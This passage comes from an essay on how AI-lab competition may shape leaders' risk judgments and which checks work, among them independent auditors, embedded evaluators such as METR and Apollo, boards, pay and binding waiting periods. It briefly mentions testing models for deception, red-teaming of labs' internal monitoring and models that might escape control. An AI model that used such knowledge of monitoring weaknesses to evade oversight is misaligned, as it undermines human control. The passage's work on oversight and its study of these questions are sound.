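Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, defended Coxon's view of the danger. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Both men thought the danger was grave, but they disagreed about what to do, and Coxon left while Hubinger stayed. Umoh describes this as the economist Albert Hirschman's choice between exit and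 voice, in which people who think an institution is going wrong can leave or try to change it from within.

If motivated belief were at work, we would expect chief executives to be more optimistic than their researchers, but their public estimates of the risk don't show this. Amodei's 25 percent is higher than the lower limit Hubinger gave, but the two numbers are not comparable because Amodei was talking about things going really badly and Hubinger about everyone dying. The labs also don't look much like Boeing, where the engineer in charge said he had not heard about a worrying test, since OpenAI's chief scientist published the warning himself.

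But agreement between leaders and staff would be less reassuring if both had adopted the same comforting belief. In Bénabou's model, beliefs spread from managers to workers, and employees of a successful lab may own shares, which would give them a financial reason to share that belief. The 1,171 signatories were also self-selected, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues. Asking leaders and a random sample of staff the same question, without publishing their names, would give a much better comparison.

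### How the predictions fare

Leaders' public statements give little evidence that competition has lowered their overall estimates of catastrophic risk. Altman, Amodei and Musk have been warning of great danger since before they were rivals, and their warnings became more urgent in 2026, when competition was fierce. Competitive pressure may have changed narrower beliefs, such as whether a pause would achieve anything or whether their own company adds to the risk. Altman told Fortune that "you get used to anything." He was talking about the personal strain of leading OpenAI, but people who had grown used to a danger might say the same.

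The record fits the view that competition traps leaders who see the danger better than the view that it changes how they perceive the danger, though not perfectly. Leaders describe the danger, ask for common rules and make some of their promises depend on what rivals do. But they have also shown that a lab can slow down alone for days or weeks. Labs may be able to manage only short delays, or leaders may have been overestimating how much a delay would set them back.

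The prediction that trailing firms take bigger risks is the hardest to test, partly because observers disagree about who is ahead. In mid-September, Karpf described Anthropic as winning and profitable, while Fortune reported that Astra had helped secure OpenAI's place at the front. If OpenAI was behind commercially, its more serious incidents would fit the prediction. But Anthropic had similar, milder incidents, and OpenAI might have run riskier experiments because its models were more capable.

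One earlier episode goes against the prediction. In late 2025, with competitors gaining on ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve it, even if that delayed advertising and a personal assistant. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to survive. This retreat to the main product was more like the caution of the mutual funds that reduced their volatility after falling behind than like a desperate bet. It also suggests that commercial pressure does not always push companies toward AGI.

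A lab's support for a slowdown is also weak evidence of whether it is ahead or behind, because a leading lab would like to keep its lead and a trailing lab would like the others to wait while it catches up. Musk could have written "Dario is right" for either reason, or because he agreed.

The most serious problem is that AI became more capable while competition intensified. Suppose a leader put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. If new capabilities doubled the odds in the leader's view, the estimate would rise to about 18 percent. If competitive pressure also reduced those odds by a fifth, the leader would say about 15 percent. An observer who saw the estimate rise from 10 to 15 percent would conclude that competition had not made the leader complacent, even though it had lowered the estimate by about 3 percentage points.

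Comparing people who work with the same capabilities and face the same rivals avoids some of this difficulty. Altman said in November that he and Brockman both thought giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed about the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). They co-founded OpenAI and have competed against the same labs for years, so something besides competition must explain their disagreement.

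## Which checks on leaders the evidence supports

A company's conduct depends on who can overrule whom as well as on what its leaders think, so Altman and Brockman can disagree about the risks and still run the same company. A check on a leader can therefore work without changing the leader's mind. This matters because a leader who underestimates the danger has no reason to ask for a check and may sincerely consider one a waste of time.

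### Auditors who do not depend on the client

Some of the strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where many factories have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years they randomly assigned auditors to these factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy.

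Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot, when 59 percent did. A clean report was therefore almost useless. Of every 100 factories, 93 got one, and at least 52 of those 93 (56 percent) were over the limit, compared with 59 percent of all factories. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut it most.

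The usual auditors had a financial reason to lie. Suppose an auditor earns 100 a year from a factory, and a bad report brings a 50 percent chance of losing the next five years' fees. Honesty then has an expected cost of 250. If a lie has a 2 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor 5,000, lying has an expected cost of only 100. Random assignment removes the cost of honesty because the factory cannot hire someone else, and repeated measurements raise the expected cost of lying.

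Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say which change mattered most. Their results also concern conduct rather than how managers perceived risk. Factory managers could have measured their own chimney emissions at any time, so the regulator probably learned more from the new audits than the managers did.

Accurate reports help only if someone acts on them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a later experiment in Gujarat, in which the same four economists had inspectors visit randomly chosen factories more than twice as often. The inspectors found more violations, but the regulator imposed costly penalties no more often than before, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

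Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used the fact that American supervisors give more attention to the biggest banks in their district. A bank that ranked high in a district of small banks therefore got more attention than a similar bank elsewhere. The banks that got more attention made safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. But supervisors were also working inside Citigroup before the 2008 financial crisis, and bank supervisors can give orders, while evaluators invited in by an AI company cannot.

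### Evaluators inside the labs

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders need to see models during training. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

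In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. But it can make METR remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reported that METR may say publicly how much access it actually had.

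Independence also depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator in September, fits these criteria poorly. Anthropic pays it directly, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. This arrangement is much like the usual system in Gujarat. Anthropic would prefer evaluators to be paid from a pooled fund or by governments, but neither kind of funding exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how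 they should report it.

METR is in a better position. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and Anthropic is discussing a trial in which nonprofit evaluators would cover their own costs. But Anthropic still chose METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The worry about authority has some basis. Anthropic has withheld voluntary access before, when it declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

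So far METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, which the auditors in Gujarat probably would not have done with the firms they audited. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, which had found a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm, and it gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. It doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After seeing the private version, METR also thought that some risks were higher, and the company's monitoring weaker, than the public version implied. 春夏冬 notes that METR wrote the review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto or cut it, and that Anthropic did neither.

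METR published two more reviews on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how competition can weaken this kind of check, since a company has more to hide when the race is closer. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them.

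Nobody has shown that METR's work changed an executive's estimate of the danger, but companies have learned new things about their own systems from it. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI.

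OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but an assessor whose client might buy it is much less independent than an auditor assigned at random.

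Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions about training and release. The second Gujarat experiment is a good reason to take this warning seriously.

### Power inside the company

An executive in charge of risk can see at least as much as an outside evaluator and may have the power to block risky decisions. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on how strong and independent their risk management was. Banks scored higher if, for example, their chief risk officer ranked among the top executives and had pay closer to the chief executive's. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on the worst days (lower tail risk).

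Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, which could explain part of this link. The study also does not show whether these banks' chief executives saw the danger themselves. But a risk officer with real authority would be most valuable at a bank whose chief executive missed it.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Dismissal is the strongest power a board has, and this board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and owed no duty to investors. Investors pressed for Altman's return, Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of those employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days the company agreed to reinstate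 Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The board had never said it was acting over a particular danger, and it explained itself so poorly that it might have lost anyway. The episode is better evidence about a board's power than about safety. A board that dismisses a chief executive cannot make the staff and investors stay, and in a competitive industry they have somewhere else to go.

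Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees would gradually gain the right to elect most of its directors, and a large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees can therefore choose directors who would support a costly delay, but they might lose that power if they used it against the wishes of nearly all the shareholders. Shareholders could react strongly to a delay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* noted that AI stocks fell in the week of the September calls for a slowdown.

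A board or trust also needs to understand what it is deciding. Kraft and colleagues' findings on innovation suggest that power is not enough without expertise, and a board that cannot follow a safety argument may be a poor judge of when to delay.

### Pay that stays at risk

Executives might take more care if they lost money when the company failed badly. Owning shares exposes them to such losses only up to a point, as Alex Edmans and Qi Liu (2011) explain in *Inside Debt*. When a company goes bankrupt, shareholders usually get nothing, whether its remaining assets cover most of its debts or only a small part. If the company also owes a manager a pension, the manager recovers more of it when more assets are left. Debt-like pay such as a pension therefore gives managers a reason to care how bad a failure would be, as well as how likely it is.

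In *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better in the crisis. As with risk officers, people who were already cautious may have chosen this kind of contract, so the pay itself may not explain the difference.

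Applying the rule for going fast to the trapped leader shows how much harder this would be for a catastrophe. Speed gives that leader an expected gain of 30, but it also adds 4 percentage points of danger, which creates an expected loss of 20. To make caution the better choice, a contract would have to put another 250 of the leader's own money at risk, two and a half times the prize. If the leader believed that speed added only 0.9 points of danger, the extra amount at risk would have to be more than 2,800.

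A catastrophe that ended the company would wipe out its shares and pension promises whatever the contracts said, so deferring pay adds no further penalty in the worst case. A clawback, which makes executives return pay they have already received, would work only if the company or a court survived to enforce it. Pay rules are more useful for preventing smaller, earlier failures, such as skipped tests, provided the board can see them.

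Executives also adapt to such contracts. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that had adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Managers at these companies manipulated their accounts less but changed real business decisions instead, for instance by cutting spending. The finance executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues had also said they would rather change business decisions than manipulate accounts. At an AI company, a clawback for breaking a written safety commitment might similarly encourage executives to write vaguer commitments.

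### Whether leaders can learn to doubt themselves

Training can make people better at forecasting. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-year tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of events around the world. Some received less than an hour of training, which included the use of base rates. Their forecasts were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The effect appeared in every year, but the tournament used questions whose answers were known soon afterward.

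In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested whether the effects of debiasing training last. Playing an instructional game once reduced several biases by about a third, and at least two months later the reduction was still about a quarter. A race among AI companies goes on for years, and nobody seems to have followed trained executives under competitive pressure for that long.

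Motivated belief is harder to correct, because people readily accept that others have it but not that they do. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff used the fictitious trial from their research on assigned sides to test ways of reducing the bias. Telling people about it did not help. When people had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap between the two sides' predictions of the award shrank from about $22,000 to about $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4. This is a large effect for such a simple exercise. The head of a lab could write down the best reasons to think that the next model is unsafe before seeing the case for releasing it.

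In a related exercise, the premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it more than other kinds of criticism did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment did not test whether their judgement became more accurate.

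Companies can also correct a forecast without persuading the person who made it. An assistant could easily have widened the finance chiefs' narrow ranges to match the market's history. There is no such history for AI catastrophes, but a lab does have records of how often its monitoring misses a planted attack, how often its tests fail to predict a model's behaviour, and how late its safety work usually is. An outsider could replace a leader's guesses with these recorded figures.

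### Staff who report danger

Employees often learn of a danger before their leaders do, as some did at Boeing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17 percent of them, about as many as any other group. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee reported being fired, forced out or moved to a different job as a result. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where the law often gives them a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries.

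Rewards for reporting wrongdoing seem to work when there is stolen money to share. A model that might escape control would involve no stolen money, so protection from retaliation probably matters more in that case. If 20 engineers know about a failed safety test, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it outside their team, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. If fear lowers each engineer's chance to 2 percent, the chance that at least one reports it drops to 33 percent.

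OpenAI staff had reason to fear speaking out until May 2024, when the company dropped exit agreements under which former employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids retaliation against staff who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The law offers less help to employees in other roles who notice a danger.

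Staff could take concerns to embedded evaluators, but OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limits what Apollo can publish. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

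None of these checks frees a careful leader from the fear that rivals will go ahead. American nuclear operators faced a related problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, because another accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for this situation. Within the year, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams inspect each plant with the help of engineers from other companies. INPO kept its reports confidential, but at a yearly meeting it showed chief executives how their plants compared. A bad result embarrassed a chief executive in front of the people whose opinion mattered most to him.

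Rees describes large improvements in how companies ran their plants, but there were no plants without INPO to compare them with. He also found that peer pressure had limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its management to change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. Much of INPO's influence came from the knowledge that a government regulator backed it.

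Like the operators, frontier labs would probably all face strict rules after a disaster at any one of them. But most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another. A lab that shared its safety methods might help a competitor release a better model, and a lab that admitted a weakness might lose customers to competitors.

### Common rules for AI companies

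The closest thing AI companies have to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company that breaks its promises risks little more than embarrassment. OpenAI has already presented its limited agreements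 with assessors as fulfilling the accord.

On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for a binding law:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
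4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Models above certain levels of capability could go ahead only with matching improvements in safety and security.

The third principle would stop a company from dismissing all its evaluators, but a company that could still choose among them might pick a lenient one. The fourth suits a leader who sees the danger but fears being overtaken, because every lab would have to wait. It also leaves less room for wishful thinking than the fifth, because it is easy to check whether 60 days have passed, while people with a stake in the answer can argue for months about whether safety has improved enough.

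Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He calls these estimates highly uncertain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). By the same model, Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force, and the company's six-week delay in pretraining would delay them by only two or three days. Lifland supports letting the government block models, but expects bitter disputes over each decision because the science of risk assessment is immature.

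OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit on capability would also bind everyone, but the companies do not yet agree on what to measure. A waiting period avoids part of this problem because it starts with each new model, although someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

California's law already requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to worry a company that has just raised $81 billion. Liability for actual damage could cost far more. Amodei wants to keep existing liability in full, so that a company could not defend itself just by showing it had obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but does not think liability would be enough alone. In a catastrophe, liability has the same weakness as pay,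 because no company could cover the damages.

### Antitrust, capture and China

An agreement among competitors to slow down can look like an agreement to sell less and charge more, and companies that made one could be taken to court. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid most of this difficulty, since companies would not have to make a deal. An exemption from antitrust law would be riskier, because companies might use it to protect their profits.

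The companies with the most at stake also know the most about the technology, so they are likely to influence any rules. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10 percent for one that takes in $500 million. A large lab could therefore support strict rules out of sincere fear and still benefit when they keep out newcomers. Karpf argues that the industry should not regulate itself at all.

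Regulators can be soft on the companies they oversee even when the rules are clear. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. This is some reason to have more than one authority oversee a company. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, which would leave a second authority in place if a federal agency became too friendly with the industry.

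American rules would not bind Chinese companies. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the most achievable agreement with China is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Common testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might prevent some misunderstandings but would not slow AI development.

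Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. The low end of Epoch AI's range for that lead is four months, which is long enough for a two-month delay but not a five-month one. A short waiting period therefore seems possible without losing the lead, but how much the lead shrank would depend on whether China also waited.

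### Which checks work on a leader who sees no danger

| What has gone wrong | Possible check | Best study | Strength of the evidence | If the leader sees no danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader is too sure of a forecast | Training and outside base rates | Chang and colleagues | Good for short-term forecasts, untested for catastrophe | Works only if the leader takes part or others can correct the forecast |
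| A stake in winning has lowered the leader's estimate | Assessors from a common pool, with a regulator behind them | Duflo and colleagues | Strong for factories, too early to judge for labs | Works if someone else can act on the findings |
| Bad news does not reach the top | Protection for staff who report it | Dyck and colleagues | Moderate, mostly about fraud | Works if staff can also report to outsiders |
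| The leader wants to gamble or to beat a rival | A risk officer or board that can refuse | Ellul and Yerramilli | Moderate, from comparisons between banks | Works while staff and owners accept it |
| The leader gives too little weight to the harm | Deferred or debt-like pay | Bennett, Güntay and Unal | Moderate for bank failures, weak for catastrophe | Hardly works |
| The leader sees the danger but fears rivals | A binding rule for all companies | Rees, and the race models | Moderate, with no trial in a similar industry | Works if someone enforces it |

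Most of the checks that frontier labs have adopted are voluntary, so they depend on leaders who already see the danger. If years of competition led a leader to stop seeing it, they might end the checks when they were most needed. The best time to make these checks hard to remove is therefore while the leader is still worried. For example, a lab could pay several years of evaluators' fees into a fund it does not control, let someone else choose the evaluators, and agree to announce any attempt to end their access.

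Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. The arrangement would be close to the one that worked in Gujarat if an independent fund paid the evaluators, the company could not choose them, and a regulator could act on their findings.
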